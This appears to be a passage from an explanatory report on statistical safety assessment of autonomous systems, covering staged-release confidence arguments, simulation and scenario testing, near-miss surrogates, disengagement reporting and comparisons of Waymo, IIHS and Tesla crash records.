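Bishop and colleagues think 90% confidence that a system has no dangerous fault is plausible for a simple, well-verified safety monitor in a controlled place such as a factory or a mine. They do not claim it for a complex learned controller, and they do not think it plausible for a car on public roads. For cars, they replace "no fault" with "a failure rate so low that it hardly matters over the period in question". In their example, the assessor is 80% confident that a car will cause no more than one accident in 100 million kilometres, and wants 90% confidence in a test period without accidents, which allows k = 3. One car drives for the first month, three for the second and nine for the third. After those 13 car-months, the record covers three times as much driving again, which is 39 car-months, or a little over four months for the nine cars. They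 limit this substitution to the first million kilometres, over which even a car at the assumed rate would have only a 1% chance of an accident.

The delivery robot would reach that kind of limit quickly. If the maker is 90% confident that the injury rate is below 1 per million hours, rather than that it is zero, the 94% for the first step falls to about 92%. In the second step of 144,000 hours, a robot that exactly met the claim would have a 13% chance of injuring someone. The maker cannot use the method to justify deploying the full fleet unless it first gathers other evidence for a much lower rate.

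The model, like the rule of three, is valid only if the machine stays unchanged and its record is a fair sample of future use. Bishop and colleagues accept that driverless cars under development do not meet the first condition. Staged releases often start with the easiest hospitals, so each expansion violates the second condition.

Finally, the model assumes a record without mishaps. One injury caused by the robot's design proves that it has a fault, and the calculated confidence drops to zero. Bishop and colleagues defend this drop for the early months, when an accident would be a strong warning. It becomes unreasonable later, because a large fleet of acceptably safe cars will eventually have an accident. They left for future work the middle period, when there have been a few mishaps but not enough for ordinary statistics.

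### Failures without a type

The method of Zhao and colleagues can handle a few failures, but how conservative it is depends on what the log records about them. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad consider a monitor that either lets a vehicle proceed or intervenes. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger, but some logs record only that it failed.

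If a log doesn't record whether each failure was a false alarm or a miss, the omission makes no difference until the first failure, but then it can matter enormously. Suppose a good monitor fails once in a million checks, nearly always with a false alarm, and misses a person only once in a billion. This monitor is then a thousand times as likely to produce the entry "one failure" as the entry "one miss". If a bad monitor's failures are mostly misses, "one miss" is much stronger evidence than "one failure" that the monitor is bad. An assessor who knows only that there was one failure can search for the worst prior distribution and still reach too favourable a result, because the search finds the worst case for "one failure" and not for "one miss".

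In the paper's main example, the assessor starts 90% confident that the monitor errs no more than about once in 9 billion decisions. The monitor then makes about 900 billion correct decisions, followed by one error. If the assessor knows the type of error and can defend a tiny minimum rate for each type, it takes about 10 trillion further correct decisions to restore 95% confidence. If the calculation leaves out the type, it gives roughly a thousandth of that number. If the assessor knows the type but cannot defend a minimum rate for each type, no number of correct decisions is enough, because a good monitor might be one that never makes this type of error, and a single instance would rule that out. When the types are unknown, the assessor can take the worst case over every possible combination of them, as with doubtful injuries in the pilot. It is easier for the hospital to have staff record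 whether the robot stopped when nobody was there or failed to stop for somebody.

The paper also considers an assessor who has some doubt that outcomes are independent. As the failure-free record grows, worst-case confidence rises at first but later falls towards zero, because a very long run without failures may mean only that conditions stayed easy.

### Koopman's objection

Koopman, who analysed the Cruise crash, rejects earning permission through clean miles. In his 2022 talk *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance*, he argued that this approach exposes other road users to undue risk, and that adding a "probably perfect" argument, of the kind that P expresses, does not fix the problem. He objects to releasing software updates to part of a fleet first for the same reason. If the car is in the unlucky 10%, someone has to be hurt before the fault is discovered, and that person may never have agreed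 to take part.

In *New systems, inevitable doubt, actual risk*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2023) respond to the objection that their approach means "gambling with people's lives" by arguing that regulators already take this gamble without stating the odds. The Boeing 737 MAX, for example, passed certification but proved unsafe. Suppose a maker has an argument that a system fails at most once in a million missions, and the argument has a 90% chance of being right. Because nobody knows how bad the system is if the argument is wrong, the risk of failure on the first mission could be anything from almost zero to 10%. They suggest, among other improvements, adding a backup argument for a more modest claim. If the maker could also show with 99.9% confidence that the system fails no more than once in a thousand missions, the upper limit on the first mission's risk would fall from 10% to about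 0.1%.

Another defence of early release is that it saves lives in the long run. Strigini cites a 2017 RAND estimate that introducing cars soon, when they prevent 10% of road deaths, would save more lives over 30 years than waiting until they prevent 90%. Koopman (2023) includes among the industry's overstatements the claim that future benefits justify taking chances now, and asks for a "do no harm" policy instead. The estimate wouldn't settle whether to release a new vehicle, because it assumes the cars are already somewhat safer than human drivers, which the maker has yet to show.

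Koopman's alternative is to base confidence on the safety case rather than on miles. An earlier article, *Positive Trust Balance for Self Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020), lists the ingredients as testing, engineering rigour, feedback from operation and a transparent safety culture. For the delivery robot, this could mean that the maker releases 50 robots only once it has evidence for each part of its safety argument, and the next 150 only once operation has confirmed the assumptions behind that argument. The team would check how well the brakes hold on mopped floors, how often the camera and the laser scanner miss the same person, and how many near misses had a cause that the hazard analysis left out. A weak brake would then stop the expansion before anyone was hurt, whereas under the staged-release formula confidence would keep rising as long as the brake had not injured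 anyone.

This is an advantage, and Bishop and colleagues do not dispute it. They present their formula as a way to quantify the kind of continually updated safety case that Koopman advocates, and they assume strict monitoring. The formula also supports Koopman's main point, because over long periods nearly all the confidence has to come from the engineering evidence. But "do no harm", taken literally, would forbid every release, and a safety case can be wrong, as the defenders' 90% example assumes. Calling a system acceptable because its safety case is complete does not account for that possibility.

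It is still disputed whether a clean stage should justify the next one when the engineering evidence has not improved. Koopman has the stronger case that it should not. In the worst case, the pilot raised the odds that the robot has no fault only from 9 to 1 to 13 to 1, and much of the apparent progress in later steps comes from reusing the original 90% prior. The formula is more useful for limiting expansion. If a maker wants to go from 10 robots to 500, even a 90% prior covers only four days of operation at 94% confidence. Statistics cannot settle whether patients should bear the remaining 6%. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that releasing a system on limited confidence is a social and political decision about acceptable risk, and Koopman's *How safe is safe enough for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) ranks who makes that decision, and on what data, as the foremost ethical issue.

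## What can simulation and chosen test scenarios add?

In scenario-based testing, testers set up dangerous situations on purpose, with a dummy on a test floor or a simulated patient in a computer model of the hospital. This is faster than waiting for the situations to come up in real corridors, where someone may get hurt.

### From a situation to a test case

A scenario describes how a situation unfolds, including the place, the people and what they do. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) lists four levels of detail at which engineers write scenarios. For the delivery robot, scenarios at these levels might look like this.

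| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Functional (plain language) | A patient steps out of a doorway in front of the robot |
| Abstract (readable by a computer) | Linked entries for the robot, the doorway, the patient and their movements |
| Logical (parameters with ranges) | The patient appears 0.5 to 3 metres ahead and walks at 0.2 to 1.5 metres per second, and the brakes slow the robot by 0.5 to 1 metre per second every second |
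| Concrete (one value for each parameter) | The patient appears 1.2 metres ahead and walks at 0.4 metres per second, and the brakes provide 0.5 |

Only concrete scenarios can be run as tests. In this one, the robot needs 1.3 metres to stop, as on the mopped floor, so it hits the patient unless they get out of the way.

Five parameters with ten values each give 100,000 concrete cases for one doorway. Since nobody can test every case of every situation, teams measure coverage, which is the share of the cases or ranges on their list that they have tested. Coverage helps teams spot what they haven't tested, but it depends on how they divide up the ranges. If a team tests low sun in steps of 10 degrees of height, and the camera is blind only between 12 and 14 degrees, it can reach 100% coverage and miss the fault. Zhao and colleagues also point out that full coverage doesn't show how much risk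 remains, so it is a poor rule for deciding when to stop testing.

### Finding faults and estimating risk

Testers looking for faults need cases that are likely to make the robot fail, while those estimating risk need cases in the proportions in which they occur in real use, which the operational profile describes. Fixing many faults may have little effect on the risk if each would rarely cause a failure. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults were so obscure that each would cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of normal operation.

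Chosen scenarios can still yield a risk estimate if the tester knows how common each class of scenario is:

overall failure probability = sum over all classes of (failure probability in the class × the class's share of real use)

With invented numbers for the delivery robot, the calculation looks like this.

| Encounter | Share of encounters | Chance of a collision | Collisions per million encounters |
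|---|---|---|---|
| A person walks towards the robot | 90% | 1 in 100,000 | 9 |
| A patient steps out of a doorway | 9.9% | 1 in 10,000 | 9.9 |
| A patient is lying on the floor | 0.1% | 1 in 100 | 10 |

The total is about 29 collisions per million encounters. If the team ran equal numbers of tests in the three classes and averaged the results, it would get about 3,370 per million, which is more than a hundred times too high. A different profile can also change the risk for the same robot. On a ward where 0.5% of encounters involve a patient on the floor and 9.5% involve a doorway, the total rises to 68.5 per million.

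### Chosen scenarios or ordinary driving

One might expect chosen scenarios to be at least the faster way to remove risk. Zhao and colleagues show that this depends on where the fault is, using a model that software researchers published in 1998. A machine has a single fault, which a randomly chosen real-life scenario triggers with probability q. If any test triggers the fault, the engineers remove it completely and add no new one. After t scenarios of ordinary driving, the expected remaining failure probability is the original q times the chance that every test missed the fault:

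q × (1 − q)ᵗ

In the first case, the fault is equally likely to show up in every class of scenario, as a smear on the robot's lens might be. If each chosen test triggers the fault with probability d, the remaining failure probability after t tests is q × (1 − d)ᵗ. Chosen tests are better than ordinary deliveries only if d is greater than q. Testing in dim light might raise d above q, but testing a robot whose lens is cleaned every morning would lower d below q.

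In the second case, the fault affects only one class. Suppose the team divides 1,000 chosen tests equally among ten classes, and the fault causes a failure in 1 of every 100 scenarios in its class. Whether these tests are more likely to reveal the fault than 1,000 scenarios of ordinary use depends on how common that class is in ordinary use.

| Share of real use in the faulty class | Method | Chance of finding the fault | Expected failures left per 100,000 scenarios |
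|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Chosen scenarios | 63% | 3.7 |
| 1% | Ordinary use | 10% | 9.0 |
| 50% | Chosen scenarios | 63% | 183 |
| 50% | Ordinary use | 99% | 3.3 |

Chosen scenarios are better than real use at finding a fault in a rare class of situations, because they test that class more often. If a team divides its chosen scenarios evenly among ten classes, the two methods work about equally well when the faulty class makes up about a tenth of real use. When the class is more common than that, real use tests it more often and is the better method. A team doesn't know beforehand which class contains the fault, so it has good reason to do some of both.

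### Making rare events common

Even a perfect simulation of ordinary hospital life would consist mostly of uneventful encounters. Suppose a visitor trips and falls into the robot's path in 1 of every 1,000 encounters, and the robot hits 1 in 100 of these visitors and nobody else. The collision rate is then 1 per 100,000 encounters. A simulation of 10,000 ordinary encounters would include about ten falls and most likely no collision.

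Importance sampling makes the rare event common in the test and then corrects for having done so. Let the visitor fall in half of the 10,000 runs. The robot now meets 5,000 falls and hits about 50 people. Each collision counts only in proportion to how much more often falls occur in the test than in the hospital:

weight = probability in real use ÷ probability in the test = 0.001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.002

estimated collision rate = 50 × 0.002 ÷ 10,000 = 1 per 100,000

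Ordinary simulation would have needed 5 million runs to produce 50 collisions.

The estimate is accurate only if the weight is accurate. On a ward for elderly patients, people might fall in 1 of every 200 encounters instead of 1 in 1,000. The true collision rate would then be 1 per 20,000 encounters, five times the estimate. More runs would not correct this, because they reduce random error but not an error in the weight.

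A missing scenario is worse, because no weight can correct for a scenario that was never tested. Suppose a child crouches behind a linen trolley in 1 of every 10,000 encounters, and the robot hits the child half the time. That adds 5 collisions per 100,000 encounters. If the simulation omits this scenario, the estimate stays at 1 collision per 100,000 encounters, although the true rate is 6.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) describes a test of driverless cars that uses importance sampling. The test selects one nearby vehicle and makes it drive more dangerously. To choose a manoeuvre, the test scores each option by multiplying how often human drivers make it by the estimated chance that it leads to a crash. Because the tested car's weaknesses aren't yet known, that estimate uses a model of a human driver in place of the car.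 A manoeuvre that people handle easily therefore gets a low score, and the test will rarely include it, even if the car's software handles it badly.

The weights come from a traffic model, which must be realistic. *TeraSim* (2025), a paper on a traffic simulator, notes that a fixed list of scenarios cannot give a real-world crash rate because it does not reflect how often each situation occurs. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), an earlier account of the same driving test, reports that its simulated traffic produced realistic rates and types of crashes.

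Not every simulator produces realistic crash rates. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation* (Liu, Prato and Markkula, 2026) simulated five junctions in Leeds with a driver model trained on more than 1,000 hours of real traffic. It ran five hours of traffic at each junction and scaled the crashes up to a year. Three junctions had no simulated crashes, one had 1,752 a year and one had 47,304. The zeros are not very informative, because a single crash in five hours becomes 1,752 a year. But the last junction had 27 crashes in five hours, which is unrealistic given that police recorded an average of 2.67 a year there. Liu and colleagues think the training data contained too few crashes for the model to learn how people cause them.

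### Checking a simulator against the road

If a simulator is less demanding than reality, it gives engineers false confidence, and if it is more demanding, they waste time on failures that would never happen. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, reviewed 235 studies that try to measure or reduce the difference between simulation and reality. They warn that making a simulator more realistic does not by itself establish that a car will pass and fail the same tests in both. For example, a simulated corridor can look photorealistic but have the wrong floor friction. Only 61 of the studies reported measurements of more than one of the following: what the sensors perceive, how the software drives, how the vehicle moves and whether the outcome is safe.

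Zhao and colleagues propose checking whether the failure rate in simulation is about the same as on the road, since a safety claim depends on this. Their worked example uses hypothetical numbers and counts near misses as failures. A car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios drawn from its operational profile (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 comparable simulated scenarios (2.25%). The testers want 95% confidence that the two rates differ by no more than 2 percentage points.

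The observed difference is 1.15 points, which is under 2, but both rates are uncertain. The standard error, a measure of how much a result varies by chance, is 0.81 points for the road rate and 0.33 for the simulated one. The square root of the sum of their squares gives a standard error of 0.88 points for the difference. The calculated probability that the true difference is within 2 points is only 83%, so the simulator fails. Doubling the simulated scenarios to 4,000, with 102 near misses, raises the probability to 91%, which is still too low.

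The testers then improve the simulator. It now produces 58 near misses in 2,000 runs, or 2.9%, and just passes. They run it 50,000 times and count 1,415 near misses. The simulated rate is therefore between 2.7% and 3.0%, a very narrow interval. But the real rate may differ from the simulated one by the 2 points that the testers allowed, so the interval for the road is:

2.7% − 2% to 3.0% + 2%, or about 0.7% to 5.0%

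Confidence in this interval is only 90%, because the simulated rate and the agreement between simulator and road each have a 5% chance of error.

The 500 road scenarios alone give 3.4% ± 1.96 × 0.81 percentage points, or about 1.8% to 5.0%, at 95% confidence. Adding the 50,000 simulated runs gave a wider interval at lower confidence. The upper end, which matters most for safety, stayed the same.

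When testers check a simulator only by its overall failure rate, they can't get a narrower interval from it than from the road tests they used to check it. Even if the simulated and real rates matched exactly and the testers had unlimited simulated runs, 500 road scenarios could not confirm agreement to better than about 1.6 points. Confirming it to within half a point would take about 5,000 road scenarios, which would already measure the real rate that precisely without a simulator. To get more from simulation, testers need other evidence that it is accurate, such as separate measurements of the brakes and sensors, or the kind of prior confidence that Bayesian methods use. Zhao and colleagues suggest a Bayesian version of the method as future work.

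A matching total can also hide errors that cancel out. For example, the simulated robot might hit people in doorways whom the real robot would avoid, but avoid people on the floor whom the real robot would hit. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their check does not detect such errors, and that a hazard missing from the simulator is much worse than a false alarm. A team can compare simulation with reality class by class, but each class then needs enough real tests of its own.

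Mixing real and simulated parts may narrow the gap between simulation and reality. In mixed-reality testing, a real robot could drive down a real corridor while software inserts a simulated patient into its camera images. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compared mixed reality, pure simulation and a real vehicle in a virtual environment against fully real runs, and found that mixed reality reproduced real failures best. Mixed reality keeps the sensor noise and braking delays that simulators tend to get wrong, without putting a real patient in front of the robot. But the robot has to drive every test in real time, so a team can't run 50,000 of them overnight.

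### Near misses

Counting crashes would have made Zhao and colleagues' example uninformative, since 500 road scenarios would most likely contain none. Near misses are common enough to count. If the hospital pilot had recorded 48 near misses, or one per 100 hours, we would know the near-miss rate to within about 28%, whereas the absence of injuries gives only an upper bound on the injury rate.

To estimate injuries from near misses, the maker needs to know how many near misses occur for each injury. If there are 1,000 near misses per injury, the robot injures someone every 100,000 hours, and the planned fleet injures 20 people a year. If there are only 100, the fleet injures 200 people a year. The pilot had no injuries, so its data can't show which ratio is right.

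Slides from the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute (VTTI) set two conditions for using near misses in place of crashes. Near misses and crashes must have the same or similar causes, and their frequencies must be strongly associated across different settings. The first condition is harder to meet than it looks, because many crashes in VTTI's data on human drivers happened because the driver did not react, while in nearly every near-crash a reaction prevented the collision. Drivers braked, swerved or otherwise reacted in 95% of near-crashes but only 66% of crashes. When the conflict was with the vehicle ahead, they reacted in all 377 near-crashes but only 5 of 14 crashes. Similarly, a delivery robot that sees patients late and brakes hard will have many near misses, but one that cannot see a patient on the floor may have none until it runs into somebody.

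Guo, Klauer and colleagues (2010), in *Task 3-Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes*, found near-crashes useful when a study is too small to include enough crashes. But they were studying which habits and conditions make driving riskier. That requires only a comparison between groups of drivers, while a claim about injuries per hour requires the actual rate.

Recent studies give mixed support. *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (2026) used human ratings of the severity of 2,000 near-crashes from a large study of everyday driving. It found that near-crashes can inform models of moderate and high-severity events, but left to future research the most extreme crashes, which are the most important ones for a safety claim to cover.

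*From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) compared hard braking with police-reported crashes on road segments in California and Virginia. Segments with more hard braking had more crashes in both states, but the coefficient linking the two was 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California. If the model uses natural logarithms, as is usual, ten times as much hard braking was associated with a 70% higher crash rate in Virginia and only a 5% higher rate in California. A manufacturer that applied one state's relationship to the other would badly misjudge how crash rates there vary with hard braking. Because the study compares road segments rather than vehicles, it offers no evidence that driverless cars with fewer hard-braking events have fewer crashes.

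Other researchers extrapolate from near misses to crashes. They measure how close each near miss came to a collision, for instance in seconds remaining, then fit a curve to the closest cases and extend it to zero seconds. Liu and colleagues did this with simulated near misses at the Leeds junctions. When they fitted a separate curve to each of the five simulated hours and averaged the forecasts, the result fell within the uncertainty interval of the police record at all five junctions. When they pooled the hours before fitting, the forecast fell within the interval at three. A conventional simulator with hand-written driving rules, which they had not adjusted to the junctions, gave no usable forecast. The learned model's success is encouraging, but the test was easy to pass. The junctions had between one and eight recorded crashes in three years, so the intervals were wide, and a guess of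 1.5 crashes a year at every junction would also have fallen within all five.

People's habits can make such a forecast inaccurate. *Trajectory-based real-time pedestrian crash prediction at intersections* (Anowar, Haque and colleagues, 2025) examines traffic in Dhaka, where pedestrians routinely cross in small gaps between vehicles. The usual formula predicted too many crashes there, and adjusting it for how much risk pedestrians normally take reduced the overestimate. Similarly, nurses who have worked beside a delivery robot for a year may pass much closer to it than they did in the first week, which would raise the number of near misses even if the danger stayed the same.

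The number of near misses also depends on how they are defined. *Dynamic road section risk identification model based on connected in-vehicle data* notes that researchers can get different numbers of near-crashes from the same driving data because they use different measures and thresholds. Under any definition, the maker should use each near miss mainly to look for its cause. Even one that reveals a camera blind spot is worth investigating, whatever the ratio of near misses to injuries.

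### Takeovers by human supervisors

When a human supervises a driverless car, most takeovers do not prevent a crash. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) examined 1,887 episodes in which a car with driver assistance was closing on the vehicle ahead. In 308 of them, about one in six, the assistance disengaged within three seconds. If even a tenth of those disengagements had prevented a crash, the car would otherwise have crashed in about one of every 60 such episodes, an implausibly high rate.

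For years, California required companies testing driverless cars to report these events, which it called disengagements. *Could Disengagement Reports Indicate Evolution of Autonomous Vehicles?* (2025) found that disengagements were declining even as the cars drove further. But companies reported inconsistently and drove in different conditions, which limits comparisons between them. The article also cites analyses in which human drivers started 75% of disengagements between 2014 and 2018, and 86% in 2022 and 2023. The total therefore depends heavily on when a company tells its drivers to step in. A company can reduce its total by telling drivers to wait longer before taking over, even though this makes the tests more dangerous.

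California stopped requiring the reports in April 2026. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that they "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because they included precautionary and routine interventions. Companies must now report a test driver's takeover only when the driver is responding to a system failure. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), they must also report driverless cars that get stuck in a traffic lane and, during testing, hard braking on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 mph. Hard braking means decelerating at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and losing at least 3 metres per second of speed.

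The new rule removes much of the noise, but it may also remove some of the most useful cases, because it defines a system failure as a malfunction that keeps the software from driving reliably on a sustained basis. If a supervisor takes the wheel because working software has misjudged where a pedestrian is going, the company may not have to report it. Uber's software in Tempe had not broken down either. A maker that wants to learn from takeovers should keep its own record of all of them, with the reason for each. It will usually need a simulator to estimate which ones prevented a crash, and the reliability of those estimates will depend on the simulator.

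## What has large-scale driverless operation shown?

Driving without a human supervisor removes the need to estimate which takeovers prevented a crash. Waymo has the largest published record of such driving. Its taxis carry passengers in more than ten US cities, and by the end of June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles in its five main areas with nobody in the driver's seat.

### Waymo's own comparison

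In September 2026, Waymo announced that its cars had been in 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have been over the same distance. The data page behind the announcement, Waymo's Safety Impact hub, gives this reduction as 94.8%, or 55 crashes, from which the two counts follow:

expected from human drivers = 55 ÷ 0.948 = 58

Waymo's crashes = 58 − 55 = 3

The same method gives the other counts below. The intervals account for chance variation in Waymo's counts but treat the human rates as exact, which makes little difference because those rates come from billions of miles.

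| Crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| An airbag opening in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| An injury, with a pedestrian involved | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84% to 97% |
| An injury, with a cyclist involved | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74% to 94% |

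Of the three serious crashes, one was in Phoenix and two were in San Francisco. The count may still rise, because Waymo includes a crash in this row only if the police report confirms a serious injury or death, and marks it "unknown" if it can't get the report before publication. The newest crashes are the most likely to be missing. If three crashes were missing, the reduction would be 90%.

Waymo's researchers set out the method in peer-reviewed papers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) summarises their results. Over the first 7.1 million miles, Waymo's cars had 80% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. Over 56.7 million miles, the biggest improvement was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. That is still the case, with 15 such injury crashes against an expected 404 for human drivers. The improvement is smaller for front-to-rear collisions, with 88 injury crashes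 against an expected 169. These now make up almost half of all Waymo's injury crashes.

The airbag crash rate has also fallen over time, which the totals don't show. An earlier count on Waymo's page was 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, or 0.48 per million. In the 200 million miles since then, there were 46 more, or 0.23 per million. Better software or easier streets may explain the fall, but the average over all 271.3 million miles doesn't describe any particular version of the software. Waymo defends pooling the versions by arguing that splitting the record would leave too few crashes in each part to draw conclusions.

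### The Insurance Institute's study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US car insurers fund, made its own count of automated-vehicle crashes in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). Companies must report these crashes to the regulator NHTSA, and until June 2025 they had to include very minor ones. The IIHS started with 1,692 reports for July 2021 to December 2024 and removed duplicates, events on private land, events that weren't crashes and crashes with the automation switched off, which left 736 usable incidents.

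They then read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 incidents, or 22%. Waymo's cars, driving without a human, were involved in 64 of these over about 50 million miles.

| City | Waymo's miles (millions) | Waymo's crashes | Waymo's crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
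|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The 95% interval for the overall reduction is 60% to 75%. The Austin result means very little because Waymo had only 2 crashes there, and human drivers would have been expected to have 1.9 over the same distance. With one fewer crash, Waymo's rate would have been 48% lower than the human rate instead of 3% higher. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin, and its page reports 84% fewer injury crashes there.

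The result depends heavily on how the crashes were sorted. Before sorting, Waymo's driverless cars had 372 crashes, or 7.4 per million miles, 83% above the human rate. Counting only the 25 definite "yes" cases gives 0.5 per million, 88% below the human rate. The first comparison is unfair because police records omit most scrapes. Waymo estimates that in 41% of its reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. Including the "maybe" cases was cautious, but the result still depends on the judgement of three people who read the companies' own accounts, and on mileage figures from Waymo.

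### How the human benchmark can mislead

Waymo builds its human benchmark from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven. Its researchers include only passenger vehicles on the types of road its taxis use, leaving out freeways, and give more weight to the parts of each city where the taxis drive most. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so the researchers divide the recorded number of injury crashes by 0.68.

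Some correction is reasonable, but Waymo acknowledges that a national estimate may not fit each city. Without the correction, the estimate for human drivers would fall from 1,024 injury crashes to 696, and Waymo's reduction would fall from 82% to 74%. The number of people Waymo says avoided injuries would fall from "at least 841" to 513.

The two benchmarks differ most in San Francisco. Waymo's is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the police records that Teoh and colleagues used give 1.27. Correcting their figure for unreported crashes raises it to 1.87, still less than a third of Waymo's. In Phoenix, the same correction makes the two benchmarks nearly equal, at 1.96 and 1.95. The remaining gap in San Francisco is probably due mostly to geography, because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo gives more weight to the dense streets where its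 taxis operate.

The institute's 35% for San Francisco may be too low for a different reason. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested that inconsistent reporting might explain the figure, and the data on human drivers are consistent with this. Drivers in San Francisco have about as many recorded injury crashes per mile as drivers in Phoenix, but only about half as many recorded crashes overall. Either they have unusually few minor crashes, or the police there record a smaller share of them. Arizona's damage threshold for a police report is also lower, at $300 compared with $1,000 in California.

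Even with freeways excluded, the roads being compared differ. In the institute's data, 48% of Waymo's crashes but only 8% of human crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less. Slower roads could explain part of the difference in severity, but nobody has the mileage by speed limit needed to work out how much. Time of day may bias the comparison against Waymo, because human crash rates are higher late at night and 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human crashes. Waymo can't adjust for this because the official mileage figures are annual averages.

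Waymo's cars are also newer than most, and newer cars have features such as automatic braking. A study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re tested whether this matters, using insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. It found that injury claims were 92% lower than for all human drivers and 90% lower than for drivers of recent cars, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The age of the car therefore explains little of the difference.

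Many of Waymo's cars are empty between trips, so there are fewer people to hurt in a crash. Of the 64 crashes in the institute's study, 31 involved an empty Waymo. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to everyone in a crash, including people outside its car, and that airbag crashes are down as much as injuries, although airbags open in empty cars too. This is a good reply about crash severity, but empty cars still lower the injury count. Jang found a reported injury in 28% of the more severe driverless crashes overall and in 44% of those where someone was riding in the car, compared with 66% for human drivers.

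Both comparisons count crashes regardless of blame, which avoids arguments about fault but leaves open whether Waymo's cars drive well or merely provoke fewer collisions. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of the 64 crashes. It rear-ended another vehicle twice, 91% less often per mile than human drivers did. Other vehicles rear-ended it 40% less often, although that could be chance. This is some evidence against the worry that the cars brake so abruptly that people hit them. However, operators' crash descriptions can mislead about which vehicle hit the other. Jang had a language model read them, and it recognised only 7 of 26 crashes in which the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck something.

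Finally, the human average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Critics consider this too low a standard, and Teoh and colleagues agree that beating it does not make a car "safe". Waymo answers that the comparison is meant to measure its effect on the roads as they are. Before release, Waymo uses its safety case to decide whether a version is safe enough.

We can apply several of these objections at once. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the expected number of injury crashes is 696. Assuming that every Waymo had been occupied would raise Waymo's count by a factor of 0.44 ÷ 0.28, from 183 to about 285. With both adjustments, the reduction is 59%. Replacing Waymo's benchmark with the institute's police figures for the four cities they cover would leave a reduction of about a quarter. That last comparison is too harsh on Waymo, because it counts every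 injury that anyone alleged in a Waymo crash but only those that police recorded for human drivers. The size of the reduction is therefore uncertain, but I know of no reasonable set of adjustments that reverses it.

### Deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes, and says that it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result. Whether that is right depends on how many fatal crashes human drivers would have had. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US rate since 2014 at about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles, which gives 3.0 to 3.8 over Waymo's distance. But the national rate includes freeways and country roads. In the four cities of the institute's study, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes in 222 billion miles, with freeways left out:

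271.3 million × 4,895 ÷ 222 billion = 6.0

This figure is higher partly because it counts vehicles, so a fatal collision between two cars counts twice. It is the better benchmark for Waymo because the company's record also counts each of its cars involved in a crash, whoever caused it.

At most three of Waymo's crashes can have been fatal, unless some are still waiting for a police report. If its cars were as dangerous as human drivers, six fatal crashes would be expected, and the chance of three or fewer would be about 15%, assuming a Poisson distribution.

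| Fatal crashes | Chance of this many or fewer at the human rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 1.7% |
| 2 | 6% |
| 3 | 15% |

Waymo could claim at 95% confidence that its cars are involved in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers if they had been in none or one, but not if they had been in two or three. Its record has also nearly reached the 275 million miles that RAND calculated were needed to show a death rate no higher than the national one, but that figure applies only to a record without any deaths.

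As further evidence, Waymo's researchers simulated fatal crashes that had happened in Chandler, Arizona, with their software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results make it plausible that the software would reduce deaths, but the simulations cover only crashes that human drivers had, not new kinds that the software might cause.

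### Tesla's smaller record

Tesla launched a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025. EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) counted 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles, or one per 57,000 miles. Tesla's benchmark for human drivers is one minor collision per 229,000 miles, so by that measure the robotaxis crashed four times as often. Fortune (2026) put the figure at eight times, using a human average of one crash per 500,000 miles.

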